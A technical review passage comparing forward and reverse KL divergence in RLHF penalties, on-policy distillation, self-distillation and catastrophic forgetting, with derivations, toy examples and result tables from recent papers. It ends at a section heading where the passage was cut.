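*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares forward and reverse KL as penalties that keep each update near the policy that preceded it. Its Dual-PPO method uses reverse KL both for this penalty and for another that keeps the model near its starting point. Dual-Mix-PPO changes only the update penalty to forward KL. On a dataset of requests for help, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three random seeds, the forward version had steadier reward curves but consistently ended with a lower reward. He, Qu and colleagues conclude that covering everything the previous policy did made the model too cautious to find better responses.

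The lower reward may have another explanation. Their formula puts r log r in the reward, where r is now the previous policy's probability divided by the current model's. In the two-token example, with the previous policy in place of the reference, this gives a gradient of −0.754, while the true gradient of forward KL is 0.400. The term penalizes the model for sampling a token that it now gives less probability than the previous policy did, and a mass-covering penalty should do the opposite. If the code follows the formula, the lower reward is weak evidence about forward KL.

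Even with a correct gradient, this experiment would not show which direction best preserves the starting model's variety, because the previous policy changes during training. Once a response has become rare under the previous policy, a forward KL penalty toward that policy does little to bring the response back.

### Forward KL toward a filtered proxy

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the result favoring forward KL in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. They found that GRPO training gradually eliminates low-probability samples of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning. Adding a general entropy bonus made accuracy collapse sooner because it also made irrelevant words more likely.

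Lp-Reg builds a proxy distribution at each position by deleting the current model's least likely tokens and rescaling the rest to sum to one. It applies a forward KL penalty toward this proxy only when the sampled token is among the least likely in the batch, was kept in the proxy, and belongs to a response that scored below its group's average. On five mathematics benchmarks, Lp-Reg raised the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.4% with GRPO to 60.2%. Replacing forward KL with reverse KL made the method significantly worse.

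Huang and colleagues explain that forward KL heavily penalizes the model for losing a token that the proxy keeps, without forcing the model to copy the proxy exactly. That explanation does not fit their on-policy runs well, including the comparison of directions. In these runs the proxy comes from the current model. If the surviving tokens have a total probability of m, the proxy multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/m, so the full forward KL is −log m, or about 0.02 nats if m is 0.98. It does not grow as a surviving token becomes rarer, because the proxy's probability for that token falls too. The penalty moves probability from the deleted tokens to the surviving ones, so much of the benefit may come from the filter.

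The exact reverse KL is infinite here because the proxy gives the deleted tokens zero probability and the model does not, so any working code has to approximate it. If the code skips the deleted tokens, the remaining sum is m log m, where m is the total probability the model gives to the kept tokens. Near m = 1, gradient descent on that sum lowers m and moves probability toward the tokens the filter was meant to exclude. The failure of reverse KL in this experiment could come from the proxy's zeros and might not occur with an ordinary reference model.

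### What a clean comparison would need

FRPO anchors the model to its starting point, Dual-Mix-PPO to its previous policy, and Lp-Reg to a filtered copy of itself, so their results could differ even if every gradient were correct. A clean comparison would use the same anchor and prefixes and change only the KL direction. Theory also predicts different optima for the two penalties at the same β, so researchers would need to tune β separately for each direction and compare models that had moved equally far from the reference. They would also need to run several random seeds and measure variety as well as accuracy.

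The gradient problem is easier to solve. For a small model, the code can sum over the whole vocabulary at each position, which avoids sampling error in the token-level KL. For larger models, Zhang and Ba multiply the estimator by π divided by a frozen copy of itself. This factor equals 1, so it doesn't change the estimator's value, but its derivative is ∇log π, which restores the missing part of the gradient. In the two-token example, it changes k3's loss gradient from 0.400 to the correct 0.198. Developers can test their own penalty code on the same example before training.

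Zhang and Ba's search experiment comes closest to meeting these requirements, and forward KL did better in it. But its anchor moved with the model, so the result may not apply to a frozen reference.

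## Whether entropy loss in distillation comes from the divergence or from on-policy sampling

Forward and reverse KL are easier to compare in distillation than in reinforcement learning. The teacher stays frozen, and the code can sum over the whole vocabulary at each position, which avoids the risk of a faulty estimator turning one direction into the other. But on-policy distillation usually changes both the divergence and the training text, so either could cause a student to lose variety.

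### Crossing direction with prefix source

To separate the effect of the divergence from that of on-policy sampling, Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations of prefix source and token-level KL direction. Each combination resembles a familiar kind of training.

| Who writes the prefixes | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Supervised fine-tuning with the teacher's full probabilities | Offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded behavior |
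| Student | DAgger | Standard on-policy distillation |

They distilled Qwen3 teachers with 4 and 8 billion parameters into a base model with 0.6 billion, using mathematics problems. They trained 16 students in all, with training responses capped at either 128 or 4,096 tokens. The table shows how each choice changed the students' scores, in percentage points averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Pass@k uses three or five attempts, depending on the benchmark.

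| Change | Accuracy, 128 tokens | Pass@k, 128 tokens | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Pass@k, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL instead of forward | +3.7 | +0.2 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Student prefixes instead of teacher prefixes | +0.1 | +1.3 | +3.5 | +3.0 |

Reverse KL raised accuracy by 2.45 points overall, but in the long runs it lowered the share of problems solved within a few attempts. Using prefixes sampled from the student improved both measures. Reverse KL also drove entropy close to zero in the long runs, while the source of the prefixes affected it much less. On these measures, the loss of variety came with reverse KL rather than on-policy sampling.

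The near-zero entropy may exaggerate the collapse. With student prefixes and long training, the reverse-KL students produced responses close to the 8,192-token limit on every benchmark. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) note in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that an average over all tokens, which Zhao and colleagues used, gives long responses more weight. Suppose a 500-token solution has an average entropy of 0.4 nats, and the model then adds 7,500 tokens of predictable repetition at 0.01 nats. The average falls to 0.03 nats, though the entropy of the solution has not changed. Some forward-KL students also produced very long responses, so reverse KL was not the only cause.

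### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Low entropy can hurt later reinforcement learning, which needs different answers to compare. Zhao and colleagues trained each student for another 1,000 steps with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and using no KL penalty. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, student prefixes and long distillation, the reverse-KL student's MATH500 score fell from about 45% to 36% during this stage, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40% to 45%.

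Those figures come from evaluations during training. The final tests allowed longer answers and show a smaller difference at the start. The table gives MATH500 accuracy before and after reinforcement learning in these tests.

| Teacher size and prefix source | Forward, 128 tokens | Reverse, 128 tokens | Forward, 4,096 tokens | Reverse, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, student | 34.3 → 42.8 | 42.7 → 43.5 | 46.4 → 47.6 | 47.4 → 39.9 |
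| 8B, student | 34.4 → 38.7 | 43.2 → 40.6 | 45.7 → 37.3 | 46.8 → 36.3 |
| 4B, teacher | 37.7 → 42.8 | 41.3 → 41.7 | 42.1 → 40.6 | 43.5 → 35.1 |
| 8B, teacher | 38.2 → 42.3 | 43.0 → 40.2 | 41.6 → 41.6 | 43.8 → 41.6 |

The forward-KL student gained more, or lost less, in all eight comparisons. After short distillation, it was mostly making up for a lower starting score, and each pair finished within about two points. After long distillation, the forward-KL student finished well ahead with the smaller teacher, but both students lost more than eight points with the larger teacher and student prefixes. Forward KL therefore seems to be a safer starting point for reinforcement learning on average, but it doesn't guarantee improvement.

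### Why forward KL raises entropy

Zucchet and Linderman explain the forward half of this pattern with an identity. When training with forward KL reaches an optimum, the student's entropy is

H(q) = H(p) + KL(p || q)

where p is the teacher, q is the student, and each term is an average over the positions in the training text. Any remaining mismatch shows up as extra entropy in the student, nat for nat.

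The proof considers what happens when the student becomes slightly more confident everywhere. The last layer of a language model gives each token a score z, called a logit, and the token's log-probability is z − log Z, where Z is the same for every token at that position. Multiplying all the logits by 1 + ε sharpens every distribution and changes the loss at the rate

average of z under q − average of z under p

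At an optimum, this rate must average to zero over positions, since otherwise a small change in confidence would lower the loss. Z cancels at each position, so log q(y) must have the same average under the student and the teacher. The negative of its average is the student's entropy under the student and the cross-entropy under the teacher. The student's entropy therefore equals the cross-entropy, which is H(p) + KL(p || q).

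The argument assumes a softmax output whose logits can be rescaled, which ordinary language models have. It holds even when the student is far from the teacher, and wherever the prefixes come from. But it applies only to the average across positions, so a student can still be more confident than its teacher at particular positions.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize forward KL, so the identity predicts that a model's entropy on its training data will equal its loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The two matched closely, even though developers often stop pretraining before full convergence. The same held for eight Pythia models.

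The match held on the data each model had last trained on. After supervised fine-tuning, it held on the fine-tuning data but not on the pretraining data. Entropy also fell during fine-tuning, despite the forward-KL objective, because fine-tuning data is less varied than pretraining text. Forward KL keeps a converged student's entropy above its teacher's, but not necessarily above the student's starting level.

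### Why reverse KL usually lowers it

Reverse KL has no matching identity. As with the penalty in reinforcement learning, it is a cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. Minimizing the cross-entropy favors tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, but the entropy term rewards the student for spreading its probability out. If the teacher puts most of its probability on a few tokens, the cross-entropy usually dominates and the student ends up with lower entropy than the teacher. If the teacher spreads its probability widely, the cross-entropy differs little between tokens, and the entropy term can push the student's entropy above the teacher's.

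A small example shows both outcomes. Suppose the student cannot distinguish two prompts, so it must use one distribution for both. After the first prompt, the teacher gives tokens A and B equal probability and rarely chooses C. After the second, it gives A and C equal probability and rarely chooses B. The optimal forward-KL student averages the teacher's two distributions, while the optimal reverse-KL student takes their geometric mean and rescales it to sum to one. The table gives the resulting entropies in nats.

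| Probability of the rare token | Teacher | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the reverse-KL student gives A, the token that suits both prompts, a probability of 0.78, while the forward-KL student gives it 0.495. Doubling the rare token's probability is enough to move the reverse-KL student's entropy from below the teacher's to above it.

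Zucchet and Linderman found the same reversal in a larger toy model, which had 64 tokens and used one matrix to turn random context vectors into logits. Reverse KL lowered entropy until there were too many contexts for the model to fit or the teacher's predictions became too diffuse. For a nearly uniform teacher, they proved that both directions lead to the same solution and that the student's extra entropy is approximately

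(1 − h/n) × (log d − H(p))

Here h is the length of the context vectors, n is the number of contexts and d is the vocabulary size. With h = 128 and n = 2,048, the student's entropy is about 94% of the way from the teacher's to the maximum possible. In the paper's language model experiments, however, reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's.

### Direction against sampling

Zucchet and Linderman repeated the two-by-two experiment in language models, using Qwen3 teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for a total of 12 runs. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both kinds of prefix. The source of the prefixes had an effect two to three times smaller. On-policy students had higher entropy than off-policy students trained with the same divergence, so on-policy sampling does not explain the entropy loss in these runs.

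This agrees with the results of Zhao and colleagues, but the confirmation is not fully independent because both studies used the same student model and training problems, and Zucchet and Linderman copied most of the earlier study's settings. They also ran each combination only once.

Forward KL appeared to reduce accuracy when the student sampled at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.6, all 12 students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on MATH500, above the base model's 42.9%. Part of reverse KL's apparent advantage may therefore come from making the student's outputs less random, which a lower sampling temperature also does.

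### Whether both directions reach the same student

In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that the usual contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering does not carry over to language models, because forward and reverse KL converge to the same student with enough training.

They are right when the student can match its teacher, since both divergences then have the same minimum. Zucchet and Linderman also show that the two gradients are equal to first order when student and teacher are close. A capable student that starts near its teacher should therefore change in almost the same way during training under either divergence. In the toy model, students with few contexts to learn reached nearly the same entropy under both.

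But extra training cannot remove the difference when the student lacks the capacity to match the teacher. In the two-prompt example, the student has an entropy of 1.04 nats at the forward optimum and 0.68 at the reverse optimum. The Qwen3 students were also much smaller than most of their teachers, and they trained for at most 1,000 steps at a low learning rate. The objection concerns the end of training under favorable conditions, so it doesn't conflict with the differences these experiments found.

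The student and teacher must also agree on every token's probability for the gradients to match, and a small KL divergence does not ensure this. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 1% and the student gives it 0.01%. If there is only one other token, the forward KL is 0.036 nats and the reverse KL is 0.009, so both are small. Yet the forward KL gradient that raises the student's probability for the rare token is about 21 times as large as the reverse KL gradient. The direction of the KL can therefore affect rare tokens long after it has stopped affecting common ones.

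### Truncating the vocabulary

Summing over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens takes a lot of compute, so many developers compare only the k most likely tokens. They must decide whether to rank tokens by the student's or the teacher's probabilities, and what to do with the remaining probability, or tail. Renormalizing rescales both models' probabilities over the selected tokens and ignores the tail. A tail bucket treats all the other tokens as one extra token.

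Renormalizing over the top tokens and grouping the remaining tokens into a tail bucket can give the student very different signals. If the teacher gives the top two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a student that gives them 0.3 and 0.1 matches the teacher exactly after renormalization, even though it puts 60% of its probability on the tail. A tail bucket would penalize the student for putting too much probability on the tail, but not for how it distributes that probability among the tail tokens.

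In the toy model, the effect on entropy depended on which model selected the tokens and on whether the loss renormalized their probabilities or used a tail bucket. When the student selected the tokens, renormalizing left entropy roughly independent of k early in training, while a tail bucket raised entropy as k shrank. When the teacher selected them, this early pattern reversed. The losses in two papers that report the same KL direction can therefore affect entropy differently if the papers truncate the vocabulary differently.

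### Self-distillation

Entropy loss can compound in self-distillation, where one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as a correct solution, which makes its predictions more certain. The student learns to match those predictions without the extra information, so it becomes more certain too. The developer then updates the teacher from the student, and the next round starts from a model with lower entropy.

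Zucchet and Linderman tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on chemistry questions, following a recipe from Hübotter and colleagues. The recipe uses a Jensen–Shannon divergence halfway between the two KL directions, and its teacher is a moving average of recent students. Entropy remained stable with these settings, but it collapsed when they either switched to reverse KL or used the current student as the teacher. Accuracy varied by only a few percentage points among the settings that avoided collapse.

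They ran each setting once, but a smaller Qwen3 model showed the same pattern on grade-school math across three seeds. In longer runs with that model, only pure forward KL left it with more entropy than it started with. They also found that a self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and colleagues describes its objective as reverse KL, but its code uses forward KL, so the published descriptions may overstate how well reverse KL works in this setting.

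Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, describe another source of narrowing. In the version they study, the teacher sees one of the student's own correct answers. Common methods supply most of these demonstrations, and each demonstration makes the teacher favor answers that resemble it. Their theory covers reverse KL to such a teacher, with an optional penalty of weight β for leaving the base model. At the optimum, the log odds between two correct answers change by

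(1/(1 + β)) × the average difference in how much the demonstrations favor each answer

where "favor" means the increase in an answer's log-probability after the teacher sees a demonstration. With a right-or-wrong reward, by contrast, the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves these odds unchanged.

Suppose a model uses method A for 60% of its correct answers and method B for 40%, and seeing a demonstration of either method multiplies the teacher's odds of using that method by nine. With β = 0, the reverse-KL optimum uses A 70% of the time. If each new student then becomes the teacher and supplies the demonstrations, A's share rises to 85% in the second round and 96% in the third. Under forward KL, the student would average the teacher's distributions, and A's share would reach only 62% after one round and 63% after two. The example supports Zucchet and Linderman's view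 that a divergence closer to forward KL can offset the narrowing, though it assumes that every round reaches its optimum.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on finding paths through graphs where several routes led to the target, some shorter and easier to find than others. Self-distillation did well with one attempt, but extra attempts helped little. On harder graphs, where the researchers had blocked some routes, the self-distilled model failed completely. It also explored fewer kinds of route than models trained with GRPO. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again did better with one attempt but gained less from more.

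Token-level entropy did not capture these losses, because a model can vary its wording at many positions and still solve a problem the same way every time. The two-by-two experiments explain changes in entropy well, but they are weaker evidence about whether a student keeps different ways of solving a problem.

### Mixing the two directions

If forward and reverse KL have opposite effects on entropy, combining them might preserve reverse KL's accuracy without the entropy collapse. Zhao and colleagues tested a weighted sum of the two losses on student-written responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Mixtures that weighted the two equally or favored reverse KL still produced very long responses. A mixture that favored forward KL kept most of the accuracy of pure reverse KL and stabilized entropy and length.

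They also found a remedy that doesn't change the divergence. Training starts with short responses, and the length limit increases only while the student's entropy stays above a threshold. Both rows below use reverse KL on student-written text with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, and the results are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Training length | Accuracy | Pass@k | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
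| Fixed at 4,096 tokens | 36.4 | 48.3 | 8,185 |
| Extended gradually | 40.0 | 54.1 | 2,688 |

The 8-billion-parameter teacher gave similar gains in accuracy and response length but a smaller gain in Pass@k. Reverse KL therefore does not always cause a severe collapse, and the length of the training text can matter as much as the divergence.

Jin and colleagues found that 18.5% of the tokens written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher came from positions with an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL. Their method keeps the reverse-KL loss at every position and adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain, defined as an entropy above 0.8 nats. About 15% to 20% of positions meet that threshold.

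Adding forward KL to reverse KL at selected positions raised Pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points over reverse KL alone, for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. Forward KL alone did slightly worse than reverse KL on most measures. Adding forward KL at every position matched or beat the selective version on Pass@8 for three of four benchmarks, but gave lower average accuracy on all four, so selecting positions seems to help accuracy more than coverage.

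An entropy bonus kept the student's entropy at a similar level but did not produce these gains. The student matched the teacher less well at uncertain positions and generally scored lower. This suggests that a student needs to learn which alternatives are plausible as well as spread its probability more widely.

Jin and colleagues also argue that reverse KL gives unstable signals when the teacher is uncertain, but their toy experiment is weak evidence for this. Its student samples only from its ten most likely tokens and adds each token's reward directly to that token's logit. The teacher always gives some probability to the other 70 tokens, so the average reward is negative. The logits of the leading tokens therefore keep falling until other tokens replace them, and a more uncertain teacher makes this worse. A constant negative reward would not have this effect under a standard policy gradient.

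*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) adjusts the target according to the student's uncertainty instead of the teacher's. At each position, the target is a mixture of student and teacher that gives the teacher more weight as the student's entropy rises. This protects the student's confident predictions, including some that Jin and colleagues' method would change because the teacher is uncertain.

In one version, the student trains on its own text with forward KL to the target (1 − α)q + αp, where q is the student's distribution, p is the teacher's, and α depends on the student's entropy. The target stays fixed during each update, so the q term adds nothing to the average gradient, which is α times the usual forward-KL gradient. This is therefore equivalent to forward KL with less weight where the student is confident. In another version, a 1.7-billion-parameter student was fine-tuned on text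 sampled from a geometric mixture of the student and teacher. Its Pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 50.0%, compared with 46.7% for training on the teacher's text and 41.7% for training on the student's own.

### Forward KL before reinforcement learning

Results on open-ended questions also favor forward KL on student-written text as preparation for reinforcement learning. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the scoring criteria for each question and trained a student, which did not see the criteria, to match the teacher's probabilities. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the student for meeting the criteria. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 0.673 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 0.607 when supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers came first instead, and 0.583 with reinforcement learning alone.

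In a 3-billion-parameter model, distillation left entropy much higher than supervised fine-tuning did. The higher entropy might have helped later exploration, but when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on more varied teacher answers, entropy rose and early rewards did not. The direction of the KL divergence cannot explain the difference in entropy, because both methods minimize forward KL. They differ in whether the student or the teacher generates the text, and in whether the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities or only on the tokens the teacher chose.

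Wang and colleagues compared the two directions in a separate test, where forward KL gave higher entropy and usually higher scores. But their reverse-KL version differentiated the k3 estimator directly as a loss, which gives a noisy version of the forward-KL gradient. The result is therefore better evidence for computing forward KL over many tokens than for choosing forward KL over reverse KL.

### Whether distillation needs KL at all

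Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the reverse-KL score with a reward of +1 if the teacher gives the sampled token more probability than the student does, and −1 if it gives less. Across seven student-teacher pairs, this matched standard on-policy distillation to within about one point. For one 4-billion-parameter student, average math accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 64.1% for reverse KL. Entropy and response length also changed in nearly the same way as with reverse KL.

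The method minimizes total variation instead of KL. Averaged over the student's samples, its +1 and −1 rewards give the gradient of total variation, up to a factor of two. This divergence is symmetric, and it produced almost the same entropy as reverse KL.

Only a small share of tokens seems to matter. Lin and colleagues kept only the sampled tokens to which the teacher gave more than about 2.2 times the student's probability, which were fewer than 1.5% of the total. Rewarding those tokens and ignoring the rest gave 64.5%. The teacher in this test was the student after further reinforcement learning, so the two models' predictions were already similar for most tokens. Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with forward KL, whose score for a neglected token can be hundreds of times larger. The size of an update would be most likely to affect entropy in that case.

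## Why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Training a model on a new task can damage its older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Most direct comparisons have found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The usual labels for their objectives suggest the opposite, since fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, which is called mass-covering, while reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes reverse KL, which is called mode-seeking.

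### Gains on one task, losses on others

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: IFEval (precise instruction following), MMLU (general knowledge) or Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle). Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO. The table shows results for the two larger models, in percentage points. "Gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task. "Drop" is the average fall in accuracy on the other two tasks as well as a mathematics test and two safety tests.

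| Model and training | IFEval gain | IFEval drop | MMLU gain | MMLU drop | Countdown gain | Countdown drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuning | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |
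| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes improved performance on the target task more than GRPO did, but it always reduced performance on other tasks more. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%.

### One peak and two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simulation. The target distribution has two bell-shaped peaks, an old one at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new one at 3.5 with the other 25%. They measure how much of each peak the learner covers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the losses once coverage of the new peak has risen by 0.9.

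A learner with a single bell curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. It loses 0.64 of the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so it forgets slightly less under forward KL, as expected from the labels.

A language model can represent many behaviors at once, so the second simulation gives the learner two curves. One starts near the old peak and the other at 0.5, between the peaks. Under reverse KL, the second curve moves to the new peak and the first largely stays in place. Under forward KL, the second curve stretches toward the new peak and then takes probability from the first, removing 0.12 of the old peak. A lower learning rate avoids this loss, but the learner then fails to reach the new peak. Reverse KL also begins to cause forgetting when the second curve starts farther from the new peak.

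These simulations change the target along with the direction. The forward-KL learner sees samples only from the new peak, as in fine-tuning on a new task, while the reverse-KL learner's target includes the old peak. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show how much this matters. Suppose the peaks don't overlap and both curves already have the right shape, so the learner only has to choose w, the weight on the old peak. Forward KL on new data is then

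KL(new peak || learner) = log [1/(1 − w)]

When the training data comes only from the new peak, forward KL is 1.39 nats at w = 0.75, where w is the learner's weight on the old peak. It reaches zero only at w = 0, when the learner has dropped the old peak entirely. If a share λ of the data comes from the old peak, forward KL is minimized at w = λ. Reverse KL to the full target is minimized at the old peak's true weight, 0.75. Reverse KL to the new peak alone would be minimized at w = 0, just as forward KL is, because either divergence is zero only when the distributions match exactly.

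| Target | Best old-peak weight, forward KL | Best old-peak weight, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New peak only | 0 | 0 |
| 75% old, 25% new | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In this model, the target distribution determines whether the old behavior remains at the optimum, and the choice of forward or reverse KL affects only how training gets there. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is more likely to preserve the old behavior than supervised fine-tuning because its target is a reweighted version of the starting model.

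The simulation is also a loose analogy for forgetting in language models. Its two peaks are alternative outputs for the same input, whereas Chen and colleagues tested forgetting on prompts they hadn't trained on. Training on Countdown can damage performance on mathematics only because the model uses the same weights for both. Li and colleagues note that reinforcement learning would, in principle, forget nothing if the model stored its behavior for each situation in a separate table entry.

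### Whose answers the model learns from

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO to find out which part protects old abilities. Their standard runs included a reverse-KL penalty toward the starting model, with β = 0.05. Dropping it made little difference except when Llama was trained on IFEval, so the penalty cannot be the main protection. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare rewards within a group, usually produced smaller gains than GRPO but about as little forgetting.

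Changing the source of the training text had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had written before training caused severe forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. But most of the forgetting disappeared when Chen and colleagues collected new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. The two Qwen models they tested still matched or exceeded the target-task accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

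Fine-tuning on refreshed answers still uses cross-entropy, which is a forward-KL loss. It is also closely related to reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and A is the model's current accuracy, then

gradient of average reward = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = A × (average of ∇log π(y) over the model's correct answers)

The right side is A times the fine-tuning gradient on correct answers that the model has just written. Without a penalty, a reinforcement learning step is therefore also a forward-KL step toward the model's current distribution with the wrong answers removed. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the same kind of step toward answers from another source. Since the two methods can share a gradient, the direction of KL cannot explain the difference between them.

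### Distance from the starting model

Training on the model's own answers might protect old abilities by keeping the model close to where it started, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used no KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and retention of older abilities. Reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lost more of them as it improved on the new task.

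The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ || π), between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task. Here forward KL is a measurement rather than a training loss. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-labeling problem. Reverse KL explained 93% in the image problem, so the result is weak evidence that forward KL predicts forgetting better than reverse KL. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

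Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a supervised control on the image problem. They took a small network that had learned to label digits and clothing, and trained it further to recognize whether a digit was even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct label, so an image of a 6 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting on the clothing images.

Suppose the starting network gives each even label a probability of 19% for that image and the odd labels 5% in total. Among the distributions that are always correct, the closest to the starting network gives each even label 20%. Its reverse KL from the starting network is 0.05 nats. A training set that labels every even digit "0" is also always correct, but a distribution that matches it has a reverse KL of 1.66 nats.

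Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the correct distribution closest to the original model. In another control, fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. Both controls used a forward-KL loss and fixed labels, so a model can retain its earlier abilities without reverse KL or fresh samples if the training answers are close enough to what it already does.

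Reinforcement learning finds solutions close to the starting policy, π₀, without anyone having to select them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradients with a right-or-wrong reward converge to the policy with the smallest KL(π || π₀) among those that are always correct. This theorem concerns reverse KL, while their empirical law predicts forgetting from forward KL. The two divergences are nearly equal for small changes, but the theorem does not explain why forward KL should predict forgetting better. It also assumes a kind of policy family that neural networks do not generally form.

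Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones does not appear to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. On the science questions, an on-policy method that used only correct answers retained about as much as GRPO. An offline method that trained the model to make wrong answers less likely forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

Forward KL predicts forgetting less reliably across different tasks. Chen and colleagues measured it in their own runs and found a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting. Training the small Llama model with GRPO on Countdown produced a forward KL of 70.6 without any loss on other tasks. Fine-tuning it on its own earlier MMLU answers lowered scores on other tasks by 34.6 points, even though the forward KL was only 39.3.

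### The learning rate

Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning at a lower learning rate caused less forgetting but could not match the higher rate's accuracy on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the worst case of forgetting, Llama 8B trained on MMLU, and reached a different conclusion. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU and lost essentially no accuracy on other tasks.

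The smaller batches probably matter because they allow more updates, so many small steps can add up. Chen and colleagues made two passes through 12,000 MMLU examples in batches of 128, which is about 188 updates. Batches of 16 would give 1,500 updates.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools. With gentler settings, accuracy was 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on older ones. On-policy self-distillation worked well over a wider range of settings than fine-tuning, but it could also cause severe forgetting when they tuned it only for the new task. Part of the gap in earlier work therefore reflects how researchers chose their settings, since the setting that scores highest on the new task can be among those that cause the most forgetting.

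Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, provide the cleanest test of how KL direction affects forgetting. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students and varied the KL direction, the source of the text and the learning rate separately. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. KL direction and text source had much smaller effects. At equal learning rates, students trained on the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less than students trained on their own text.

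Forward KL also kept accuracy on the new task between 71% and 73% at both rates, so the model could forget little without using reverse KL or learning less. These results come from small student models, mostly short answers, and teachers from the same model family. Fine-tuning on text from a very different model could still cause more forgetting.

In one test of style, the effect of KL direction did depend on the source of the training text. When the teacher reasoned in Spanish, students trained with reverse KL on their own English text mostly kept answering in English. Students trained with the other three combinations of direction and source switched almost completely to Spanish. On English text, the teacher still assigns some probability to continuing in English, and reverse KL allows the student to concentrate on that option.

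The direction of KL alone explains little of why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own text explains more, because it tends to lead to solutions close to the original model and makes the result less sensitive to the learning rate. But careful supervised fine-tuning can limit forgetting to a similar degree without using such text.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

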